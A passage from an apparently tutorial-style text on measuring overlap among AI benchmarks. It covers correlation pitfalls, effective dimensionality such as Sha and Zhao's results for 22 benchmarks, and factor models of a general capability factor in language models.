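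In the invented example, Python's redundancy is (0.9 + 0.7 − 0.8)/3 = 0.27. Java gives almost the same ranking, but Python's score is low because the trade-off with brevity cancels most of the overlap. Wang and colleagues, who apply a similar formula to single items, take absolute values first. That would raise Python's redundancy to 0.80, but would again count the trade-off as overlap. It is safer to look at each test's highest correlation as well as its average.

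Zhang and colleagues applied their measure to models that take both images and text. Across 18 benchmarks, a random half of the items generally ranked the models almost as the full set did, with a correlation above 0.95. Predicting the models' actual scores about as well took more than 90% of the items. The researchers also found more overlap between categories among weak models than among strong ones, an early sign that the result depends on which models are tested.

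Zhang and colleagues' study of four mathematics benchmarks, with 37 models, shows why low redundancy is hard to interpret. The four correlated only moderately, and MathVista had the least in common with the rest. Some of that difference came from questions outside traditional mathematics rather than from a distinct mathematical skill. These questions made up 30–40% of MathVista and included general questions about pictures. When the researchers removed the general ones, MathVista's overlap with the other three benchmarks rose. They conclude that a benchmark meant to represent a whole domain should have high redundancy, and one meant to fill a gap should have low redundancy.

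Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (15, according to its method description), chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and sorted them by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median Spearman correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Model rankings therefore tend to be only somewhat more similar between benchmarks in the same category than between benchmarks in different ones.

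These figures are rough because they come from only five models. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking of five lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will correlate highly, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that some unrelated benchmarks in its own data correlated highly only because the few models they shared were all frontier models, and whichever was strongest overall tended to come first on both.

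*MTEB-BR* (2026) found a similar gap in a larger sample, though the correlations were lower overall. It compared 93 models that turn Brazilian Portuguese text into embeddings, using 22 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.67 within categories and 0.51 across them. Among the tasks that require models to cluster texts, the mean was only 0.47, slightly below the mean for tasks from different categories.

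### What correlation misses

**Tests on which all models score the same.** If every model gets the same score on a test, its correlation with any other test is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tasks for AI agents, had to drop 731 of its 6,627 tasks for this reason. A cluster analysis based on correlations would also leave out a safety test that every current model passes, even though the next model might fail it.

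When tests are nearly saturated, correlations between them can rest on tiny differences in score. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports that handling a change of topic in conversation correlated above 0.93 with several measures of safety, and suggests that both depend on robustness to context. But the topic-change task belongs to a benchmark on which all nine models scored between 85% and 94% overall, so their ranking could easily change in a second run.

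**Noise.** Scores vary with the choice of items and with randomness in a model's answers. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation between models' scores that comes from real differences and not from such noise. If the errors in two tests are independent, the correlation that an analyst observes is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

Two tests of exactly the same skill, each with a reliability of 0.6, would therefore correlate at only 0.6, and many cutoffs would put them in different groups. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed correcting for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correction fails when the estimated reliabilities are close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied it to two ways of scoring training images and got correlations above 1, which are impossible,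 in 70 of 100 image classes. Noise can also raise a correlation if both scores come from the same run and share its errors.

Noise makes a test look more distinctive than it is. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports that AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, agrees only moderately with other mathematics benchmarks, and attributes this to its unusual difficulty. But the competition has just 30 questions, so noise may be part of the reason. Navasardyan and Davtyan likewise say that noise may partly explain why three benchmarks were the hardest to predict from the rest of their suite. Only repeated runs could show whether those benchmarks measure something distinct or are just noisy.

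**Scoring rules.** Two tests of the same skill can also rank models differently because they score answers differently. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Two of the benchmarks include tasks on rating the severity of software flaws and naming the group behind an attack. The researchers compared rankings using *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the two benchmarks, τ was only 0.29 for rating flaws and 0.24 for naming attackers. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.29 means that the two tests put roughly 16 pairs in opposite orders. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to scoring rules, such as whether a model gets credit for naming a hacker group by its alias. Across all 23 tasks, the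 correlation between how similar two tests' content was and how similarly they ranked models was 0.516, so content is a moderate guide to which tests will agree.

**Different failures behind the same total.** Suppose a biology test and a law test each have 50 items that require recall and 50 that require reasoning, and that three models get these results on both:

| Model | Recall | Reasoning | Total |
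|---|---|---|---|
| F | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| G | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| H | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Biology and law correlate at exactly 1 because each contains the same mixture of recall and reasoning items. A cluster analysis of subjects would therefore find one group and miss the difference between the two kinds of item. The models rank F, H, G on the recall items and in the reverse order on the reasoning items.

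Something similar may be true of MMLU-Pro. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 72 models on 1,000 of its items. The four factors that best explained the differences between models seemed to reflect kinds of thinking: multi-step quantitative work, recall, explaining concepts, and applied judgment. GPT-5 proposed these names and people revised them, so they are tentative. Items from a single subject, such as physics or psychology, could differ greatly in which factors they depended on. These differences are compatible with Sha and Zhao's correlation of 0.95, because averaging over a subject can hide them.

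Total scores also hide reversals in particular areas. SWE-bench Verified takes its items from several software projects. Sha and Zhao found that for 32% of pairs of AI agents, the one with the lower total did better in at least one area. On the astronomy library astropy, the second-ranked agent overall solved 54.5% of the items, while the third-ranked agent solved 77.3%.

### Why item-level results need to be public

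To detect such patterns, an analyst needs *item-level* results, which record how each model did on each item, rather than a table of benchmark totals. The analyst can then regroup the items. Item-level results also help estimate noise, because the analyst can split a test's items into two random halves and check how well the halves agree.

Item-level results can also expose faults in a test. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 simple deduction puzzles from bAbI about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles formed three clusters, which largely matched the animal in the correct answer. The models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, so their scores partly reflected this habit instead of deduction. In MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, they found items that models with high scores on the rest of the test failed more often than models with low scores. Such items may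 be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

Access to these data varies by field. Sha and Zhao could study function calling and software engineering in detail because those leaderboards publish results for each item. Developers of robotics models mostly publish totals, so Navasardyan and Davtyan had to work with whole benchmarks. Even then, they had to run the tests themselves to get 159 of their 564 scores. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over eight million scored responses.

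The main objection is that published items end up in training data, so models may have memorised the answers. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours whoever owns the closed data, and that open results help outsiders detect memorisation. But detecting memorisation doesn't undo it. A developer could instead keep the text private and publish only a number for each item and a record of which models passed it. Outsiders could then compute every correlation and cluster the items, but they couldn't explain the clusters, because in the bAbI case Jiang and colleagues had to see the answers to work out what the three groups had in common.

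Clustering single items is also difficult because pass-or-fail items of unequal difficulty can never correlate perfectly, even when they depend on exactly the same skill. Suppose nine of ten models pass an easy item and five of those nine also pass a hard one. The correlation between the two items is only 0.33, because four models pass the easy item but fail the hard one. An analyst who applies the same correlation cutoff to items as to whole benchmarks will therefore find too many groups.

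## Estimating the effective number of dimensions

An analyst can avoid choosing a cut, as cluster analysis requires, by calculating a count directly from the eigenvalues, the amounts of variance that the principal components capture. The *effective dimensionality* (ED) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

ED is 3 if three components capture equal amounts of variance and the rest capture none, and 1 if a single component captures all of it. Most real cases fall in between and give fractions. The scores of models A to D on Python, Java and translation gave eigenvalues of 2.09, 0.91 and 0, so their ED is 3² / (2.09² + 0.91²) = 1.7. It is below 2 because the first component is much larger than the second.

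Physicists call this formula the *participation ratio*, and neuroscientists use it to count independent patterns in recordings of brain cells. An equivalent form is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is a component's share of the total variance. Squaring the shares gives the large components most of the influence. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The five components had shares of 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6%. The squared shares add up to 0.815, so ED is 1.2.

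Other formulas give different counts for the same scores. The *stable rank*, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is 1.1. A version based on Shannon entropy, which gives small components more weight, is 1.5. The ordinary *rank*, which counts every component with any variance, is 5. A claim that a suite has "about one dimension" therefore means little unless it names the formula used.

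### Tests that all correlate equally

Suppose k tests all correlate with each other at r. We can find their ED without calculating each eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix (the table of correlations between all pairs of tests) add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is k because every test correlates perfectly with itself. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. The k diagonal entries contribute 1 each, and the other k(k − 1) entries contribute r² each. So

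ED = k² / [k + k(k − 1)r²] = k / [1 + (k − 1)r²].

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2015) derives the same formula for groups of brain cells. It also points out that ED approaches 1/r² as k grows but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
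| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.73 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.73 is realistic for AI benchmarks. It was the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) also found an average of 0.73 across 12 tests. At that correlation, ten tests count as 1.7, and adding more tests can't raise the count above 1.9. Mental tests given to people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, so ten of those would count as 3.1 to 3.5.

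Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so the formula needs the average squared correlation. This equals the square of the average correlation plus the variance, so variation lowers ED further. If the variation is small, using just the square of the average works well. For example, the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro have an average correlation of 0.95, which gives an ED of 1.1, the same value Sha and Zhao report from the actual scores.

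The tests may involve two or more skills despite the ceiling. For example, suppose a shared ability accounts for 73% of the variation in each score on 100 tests, and a separate skill, unique to each test, accounts for the other 27%. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.73. The scores depend on 101 skills, but ED is 1.9 because each separate skill contributes little to the total variation.

### Results for 22 benchmarks

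Sha and Zhao calculated ED for 22 benchmarks in eight fields, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. For most benchmarks, they started with a table of which models passed which items. They subtracted each item's average pass rate so the result would reflect how models differ instead of which items are hard, and then found the components. For some benchmarks, they had only a few scores per model, such as one for each level of difficulty. The last column below shows what ED would be if the results were random.

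| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks × models | ED | ED if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruct | programming | 1,140 × 126 | 33.0 | 113.5 |
| BigCodeBench, complete | programming | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 |
| BigCodeBench Hard, complete | programming | 148 × 199 | 18.5 | 84.9 |
| BigCodeBench Hard, instruct | programming | 148 × 173 | 18.3 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 |
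| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | 49.6 |
| LiveBench | mixed | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | 139.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, subtasks | mixed | 43 × 188 | 4.5 | 35.0 |
| BBH | reasoning | 24 × 188 | 4.4 | 21.3 |
| SWE-bench Test | software repair | 1,839 × 24 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| SWE-bench Lite | software repair | 299 × 84 | 3.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | software repair | 301 × 13 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
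| MuSR | reasoning | 3 × 188 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| AgentBench | agents | 5 × 25 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | software repair | 301 × 12 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, main scores | mixed | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Berkeley Function Calling | function calls | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 |
| GPQA | science | 3 × 188 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH | mathematics | 7 × 188 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| GAIA | agents | 3 × 3,098 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
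| EvalPlus | programming | 4 × 125 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

ED can't exceed the number of tasks or the number of models, whichever is smaller. GAIA's table could not have given an ED above 3, so its ED of 1.2 is weak evidence of how varied GAIA's questions are.

The six main scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard amount to 1.7 effective dimensions (ED). Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changes the suite's ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) reports similar results from other samples of models, with an ED of 1.9 for the same six benchmarks and only 2.1 for a suite of twelve. A much more varied collection of 31 benchmarks, including tests of agents, images and writing, had an ED of 7.1 across 49 leading models.

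The function-calling benchmark has an ED of 1.5, although its 20 categories formed seven clusters. Both results can be right because the largest component accounts for 81% of the variation between models, and 1/0.81² is about 1.5. Any differences between the clusters are in the other 19%, which hardly affects ED.

Sha and Zhao warn that averaging items into categories can make a benchmark look more varied than it is. In function calling, the second component accounts for 26% of the variation between category scores but only 5% of the variation between item results. But averaging had the opposite effect on MMLU-Pro. Its ED is 6.8 for items and 1.1 for subjects, perhaps because averaging thousands of items removes most of their random errors.

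### What random results would give

An ED of 7.9 for 500 tasks looks low, but the number of models also limits ED. To see by how much, fill a table of T tasks and N models with random numbers that have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries, about TN. To get the sum of the squared eigenvalues, multiply each task's row by every task's row, entry by entry, add up each set of products and square the totals:

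- A row multiplied by itself totals about N, or N² when squared. There are T such cases.
- Two different rows have a total that averages 0, but its square averages N. There are about T² such cases.

The sum is TN² + T²N, or TN(T + N), so

ED ≈ (TN)² / [TN(T + N)] = TN / (T + N).

For SWE-bench Verified this is 500 × 134 / 634 ≈ 106. Sha and Zhao had results from only 134 agents, so the 500 tasks would count as about 106 dimensions even if they had nothing in common.

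The observed ED was well below the random value for every benchmark with more than a handful of tasks, and significantly below it for all 22. This is a weak test of redundancy because it only rules out a benchmark with no shared structure, and any benchmark on which strong models usually beat weak ones would pass. Evaluators normally want to know whether a benchmark measures more than one skill, so a better comparison is with data simulated from a single skill. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which studies a set of very hard exam questions called Humanity's Last Exam, comes closer to this. Its simulations have the same 29 models and 428 items as the real data, and they reuse each item's estimated difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

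The random baseline is a special case of a more general rule. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that, under certain assumptions,

1/ED_observed ≈ 1/T + 1/N + 1/ED_true,

where ED_true is the value for unlimited tasks and models. If there is no structure, ED_true is infinite and the random baseline remains.

This rule works well on Sha and Zhao's data. Using it to correct only for the number of models raises the ED of BigCodeBench from 28.9 to 35.6 and that of SWE-bench Verified from 7.9 to 8.4. Sha and Zhao estimated the same limits by calculating ED for smaller sets of models and fitting a curve, and got 35.4 and 8.4. With only ten models, the ED of BigCodeBench fell to 7, and the rule predicts about 8.

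The rule also shows when the number of models alone cannot explain a difference in ED. MMLU-Pro had an ED of 6.8 with 47 models but 20.8 in a second set of results with 118. Sha and Zhao attribute the increase to having more models, but by the rule, this alone could not have raised ED above 8. The second set must also have contained different kinds of models or noisier results.

### How many of BigCodeBench's dimensions are real

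BigCodeBench asks models to write short programs using existing software libraries. Its ED of 29 is far higher than any other benchmark's in the table, so Sha and Zhao checked it in two more ways.

They first used *parallel analysis*, which keeps a component only if it is larger than expected in random data of the same shape. They shuffled the results 100 times, found the components each time, and kept the eight real components that exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. The first was 12 times its threshold, but the eighth was only 3% above its own. A second version of the analysis gave nine components.

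A formula that Wang uses shows why the threshold matters. If k tests are unrelated, chance alone can produce eigenvalues of up to about

(1 + √(k/n))²

in a sample of n models. For 1,140 tasks and 153 models this is 13.9, or 1.2% of the total variance. The ninth component of BigCodeBench also accounts for 1.2%, so it is about as large as chance would produce. An older rule, the *Kaiser criterion*, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 and would have counted 43.

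For the second check, Sha and Zhao randomly divided the models into two halves 50 times and compared the resulting components. The first component had an average correlation of 0.86 between halves, the second had 0.69, and all later ones were below 0.5. They conclude that BigCodeBench has about eight or nine significant dimensions, of which two or three are reproducible.

The first component is general programming ability. The second separates models that specialise in code from general-purpose ones, and the third separates models trained to follow instructions from those that were not. Two or three may be too few, because components of nearly equal size can mix or swap places between samples. The third, fourth and sixth components account for 2.2%, 1.5% and 1.4% of the variation. If two such components swapped places, each would look unstable even though both halves contained the same two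 dimensions. Comparing all eight components as a set between the halves would avoid this problem.

Sha and Zhao also tested whether BigCodeBench's high ED came from its range of libraries. ED was about 18 for 100 tasks that all used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, and about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. It was about 10 for the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures.

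The range of libraries therefore made little difference. Whether two tasks used the same libraries also barely predicted whether the same models passed them. Shared libraries, differences in difficulty and the length of the solution together explained only 10.6% of the variation in the correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logic of each task, such as its algorithm and how it branches and loops. But they didn't measure this logic, and some of the 89% could be noise, which only repeated runs would reveal.

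### Why ED can be too low or too high

Sha and Zhao call ED an "upper bound" on how many things a benchmark measures. In their simulations, which had 500 tasks, 100 models and one to 20 abilities, ED was 1.5 to 8 times the true number, and the errors were largest when there were few abilities. But the formula doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Chun and colleagues point out that ED never exceeds the number of components with any variance, so it is a lower bound on the rank.

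Suppose a suite has six tests and covers two unrelated skills. Tests of the same skill correlate at 0.9, and tests of different skills don't correlate at all. If each skill has three tests, the squares of the correlations add up to 6 + 12 × 0.81 = 15.72, and ED is 36/15.72 = 2.3. If one skill has five tests and the other has one, the sum is 6 + 20 × 0.81 = 22.2, and ED is 1.6. ED is therefore too high in the first case and too low in the second.

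Adding a test can therefore lower ED, although it can't reduce the number of skills that a suite covers. In Sha and Zhao's data, adding a subtask of BBH to the Open LLM Leaderboard raised ED by 24%, while adding a subtask of MATH lowered it by 28%. Their table comparing methods also contains a counterexample to the upper bound. Function calling has an ED of 1.5 there, but three factors by parallel analysis. (Elsewhere they count only one significant component for it.)

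This matters most for skills that few tests cover. If a safety suite has fifty tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and one of whether it reports its own mistakes, that one test will hardly affect ED, even if no other test covers the same behaviour.

Noise has the opposite effect. The average correlation between two BigCodeBench tasks is 0.13, ignoring signs. Imagine a benchmark with 1,140 items that all depend on one skill, but so noisily that every pair correlates at only 0.13. With unlimited models, its ED would be

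1,140 / (1 + 1,139 × 0.13²) = 56.

With 153 models, the ED would still be about 41, which is higher than the real benchmark's 29. An ED of 29 is therefore not evidence that BigCodeBench measures more than one skill. The eight components that passed the shuffling test are better evidence, because noise that is independent from item to item should not produce them.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also raise ED, because items of unequal difficulty can't correlate perfectly. The six main scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an ED of 1.66. When Sha and Zhao replaced each score with a pass if it was above 40% and a fail otherwise, ED rose to 2.96 for the same models and benchmarks.

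One remedy, described in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), is the *tetrachoric correlation*. The analyst assumes that each model has an unobserved continuous quantity for each item and passes the item when that quantity exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets the thresholds from the pass rates, then finds the correlation between the quantities for two items that best fits how often models pass both, only one or neither. If every model that passes a hard item also passes an easy one, the estimate is close to 1, even though the ordinary correlation may be only 0.33.

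With this correction, Sha and Zhao's estimates fell by about half, to roughly 16 for BigCodeBench, 4 for SWE-bench Verified and 1 for function calling. The correction deals with unequal difficulty but doesn't remove noise from the models' answers, and it needs many models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports that the tetrachoric correlations from 29 models and 428 items were a combination that no real set of variables could have, which ruled out its planned factor analysis.

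An evaluator could remove noise by running each model twice on every item and using a method that Chun and colleagues developed for brain recordings. They multiply results from the first run by results from the second, instead of multiplying results within one run. Random errors in the two runs are independent, so they cancel on average, while real differences between models appear in both. Chun and colleagues also correct for small samples by leaving out products in which the same row or column appears twice. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses a similar split to measure the internal states of language models, after finding that noise made ED too high and small samples made it too low.

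### When the number is useful

ED is most useful for comparing benchmarks under the same conditions. When Sha and Zhao cut their benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models each, BigCodeBench had an ED of 19.7, SWE-bench Verified 7.5 and function calling 1.5. The order was the same as in the full data, so differences in table size don't explain it. Noise could still explain part of it, because noisier items also raise ED.

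The data being compared also has to be prepared the same way, because the preparation heavily affects the size of the gap in ED. Subtracting each task's average pass rate gives BigCodeBench an ED 19 times that of function calling. Subtracting each model's average instead gives 4.4 for BigCodeBench and 3.1 for function calling, and subtracting both averages gives 62.3 and 3.6. BigCodeBench has the higher ED in all three cases.

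A low ED is a useful warning for a suite of benchmark totals, because totals average over many items and so contain less noise than single results. An ED of 1.7 for six scores correctly indicates that one or two differences between models account for most of the variation. An evaluator should then check the individual correlations to find which tests overlap, and the smallest components to see whether any of them reflects an unusual test.

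A high ED is a poor goal for a benchmark designer. Sha and Zhao wrote a program that selects tasks one at a time, always adding the task that raises ED the most. Fifty BigCodeBench tasks chosen this way had an ED of 37.8, almost the same as the 37.7 that random results for 50 tasks and 153 models would give. The selected tasks still ranked models much as the full benchmark does, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85, so they were not pure noise. But a designer who follows this rule will favor tasks with unrelated results, whether the tasks require different skills or are merely unreliable.

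An evaluator who wants to save money by running fewer tests can directly measure how well different numbers of factors predict missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tests this by hiding known scores from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, then predicting them. Two factors gave the smallest error. This doesn't show that only two skills exist, because only 23% of the table was filled in, which may have been too little data to estimate a third factor well. The paper adds that even a benchmark with a predictable score can be worth running, because the individual answers show where a model fails.

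## Factor models of a shared skill

ED counts all variation together, so noisy items and unusual skills both raise it. A *factor model* instead divides the variation in each test's scores into a part shared with all the other tests, a part shared with a few similar tests, and a remainder.

Suppose half of the variation in Python scores comes from a general skill g, 30% from a programming skill s that only programming tests need, and 20% from a remainder e. If the three are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the standardised score is

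Python = 0.71g + 0.55s + 0.45e.

The three numbers are *loadings*, and their squares are the shares of the variation. If the Java test has the same loadings but its own remainder, the two tests correlate at 0.71² + 0.55² = 0.8. An algebra test with the same general loading, but a mathematical skill in place of s, correlates with each of them at only 0.71² = 0.5. An analyst has only the correlations and must infer the loadings from them.

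The remainder contains both random error and any skill that only one test requires.

In principal component analysis, by contrast, a component is a weighted sum of the scores, so it includes some of every test's remainder. Suppose a suite has tests of Python, Java, algebra and geometry, all with the loadings above. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 70% of the variation, although the general skill accounts for only 50%. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/k and the general factor's share is r, so the gap shrinks as tests are added. With four uncorrelated tests, the component's share is 25% and the factor's is zero.

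### Four structures for the same scores

Analysts usually choose one of four structures. In the table, test j belongs to group k, and test l belongs to either group k or group m. All scores and factors have a variance of 1.

| Structure | Score on test j | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | λⱼg + eⱼ | λⱼλₗ | λⱼλₗ |
| Correlated factors | λⱼfₖ + eⱼ | λⱼλₗ | λⱼλₗψₖₘ |
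| Hierarchical | λⱼfₖ + eⱼ, with fₖ = γₖg + dₖ | λⱼλₗ | λⱼλₗγₖγₘ |
| Bifactor | λⱼg + μⱼsₖ + eⱼ | λⱼλₗ + μⱼμₗ | λⱼλₗ |

The one-factor structure has a single skill. In the correlated-factors structure, each group of tests has its own skill f, and ψ is the correlation between two of these skills. The hierarchical structure explains those correlations by a general skill that affects the group skills. Each group skill also has its own part d. In the bifactor structure, the general skill affects each test directly, and the group skills s are uncorrelated with it and with each other.

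The four-test suite shows how hard it can be to choose a factor model. Its two programming tests correlate at 0.8, as do its two mathematics tests, and the other four pairs correlate at 0.5. One factor can't reproduce these correlations. With equal loadings, its best fit predicts 0.6 for every pair. Two correlated factors reproduce them exactly if every loading is 0.89 and ψ is 0.625. The hierarchical structure with γ = 0.79 and the bifactor structure with the loadings from the Python equation also reproduce them exactly.

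One analyst could therefore report two related skills, while another could use the same correlations to report three, one general and two specific. Both models would fit equally well by any measure of fit.

Larger suites can separate the structures. Six groups have 15 correlations between their skills, and the hierarchical structure must produce all 15 from six values of γ. It also requires every test in a group to have the same ratio of general to group skill, while the bifactor structure allows the ratio to vary.

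In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which tests load on which factors and checks how well that model fits the data. In *exploratory* factor analysis, every test can load on every factor. Many sets of loadings then fit equally well, and the analyst picks one that is easy to interpret, so the names of exploratory factors deserve some caution.

### Single items

*Item response theory* applies the same idea to items that a model passes or fails. In a common version, a model with ability θ passes an item with probability

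P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, this is the simple formula that Zhou and colleagues used to compare abilities with demands.

The bifactor version replaces a(θ − b) with a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b, where θ₀ is general ability and θₖ is an ability specific to the item's benchmark. Because the formula adds the two abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

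These methods normally assume that once we know a model's abilities, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. When this assumption fails, the items have *local dependence*. For example, a model that misreads a passage may fail all five questions about it, however well it usually reads. Those five items provide less information about its reading ability than one question on each of five passages.

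### How many factors to keep

Many analysts choose the number of factors using parallel analysis, the comparison with random data that Sha and Zhao used. This reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a skill, but it can miss real skills when the general factor is strong.

In the four-test suite, the second eigenvalue, which reflects the difference between programming and mathematics, is 0.8. In random data for four tests, it would be about 1 or slightly more, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor, and testing more models wouldn't help. The eigenvalues must add up to 4, and the first is 2.8, which leaves too little for the second to exceed its value in random data. AI benchmarks usually have a strong general factor, so finding only one factor through parallel analysis is weak evidence that no group skills exist.

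*Fit indices* provide a second check by comparing the correlations a structure implies with the observed ones. The simplest, SRMR, is roughly the typical size of the differences. The one-factor structure misses two of the suite's correlations by 0.2 and four by 0.1, and its SRMR is 0.11. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so it penalises structures with many adjustable loadings. CFI and TLI measure the improvement over a structure in which no tests correlate, and 1 is a very good fit. By common conventions, an acceptable structure has an SRMR and RMSEA of at most 0.08 and a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95.

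### Early studies found three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using a method that balances fit against simplicity, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation in scores. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but language modelling and reasoning at only 0.22.

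The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable, since they had 29 models from which to estimate the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, gave three similar factors.

The language-modelling factor could partly reflect how the tasks were scored rather than a distinct skill, because at least three of its four main tasks used the same unusual score, based on how well a model predicts text. But models tuned to follow instructions tended to do worse on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on reasoning (0.44). A difference in scoring alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

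David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, with 12 tests and 591 models from a public leaderboard after removing near-copies. They expected a general skill above four group skills taken from human psychology (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge). This hierarchical model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible.

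Parallel analysis then indicated one factor. But a one-factor model fitted badly, with a TLI of 0.814, as we would expect if parallel analysis had missed a group skill. Adding a second factor raised the TLI only to 0.870.

The structure they settled on was a bifactor one, with a general factor and a single group factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in studies of people. The CFI was 0.984. The RMSEA follows from the total misfit (χ² = 250.42), the 44 degrees of freedom and the 591 models:

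RMSEA = √[(250.42 − 44) / (44 × 590)] = 0.089.

This is slightly above the usual limit. Ilić and Gignac accepted it because the SRMR was only 0.025.

They adjusted this structure to fit the data. For example, they let the residuals of three pairs of tests correlate, including two history tests whose scores correlated at 0.97. The general factor would probably appear again in a new sample, because every pair of tests correlated positively, but the single group factor is less certain.

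If we add up the 12 scores, the general factor accounts for 94% of the variation in the total, far more than its share of the variation in a typical test. This is because the general parts of the scores add up, while the other parts mostly average out. As a suite grows, its average therefore becomes a purer measure of the general factor, and we can learn little from it about the separate skills its designers added.

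The general factor may have been stronger than in people partly because the tests were so reliable. Their median reliability was 0.97, and noise lowers correlations. But the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, well above the usual figure for human tests. The selection was also narrow, since all 12 tests used text and none measured spatial ability.

Kearns argues that the general factor in such studies largely reflects model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, so a linear relation with size leaves over two thirds of its variation unexplained. Kearns's objection still matters for interpretation, because size is a known design choice rather than a hidden ability. In his alternative statistical model, size influences several abilities, which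 in turn influence the scores. This model fitted better than an ordinary factor model and had no dominant factor that tracked size.

### Larger suites and newer models

The general factor also appears in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every loading was above 0.76, so each benchmark shared at least 58% of its variation with this factor.

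Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The result is strong evidence that the benchmarks overlap but, given how parallel analysis works, weaker evidence that they measure nothing else. The researchers' new tests suggest that the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Scores on visual puzzles, in which a model completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. This figure is rough because at most ten models had results on these puzzles.

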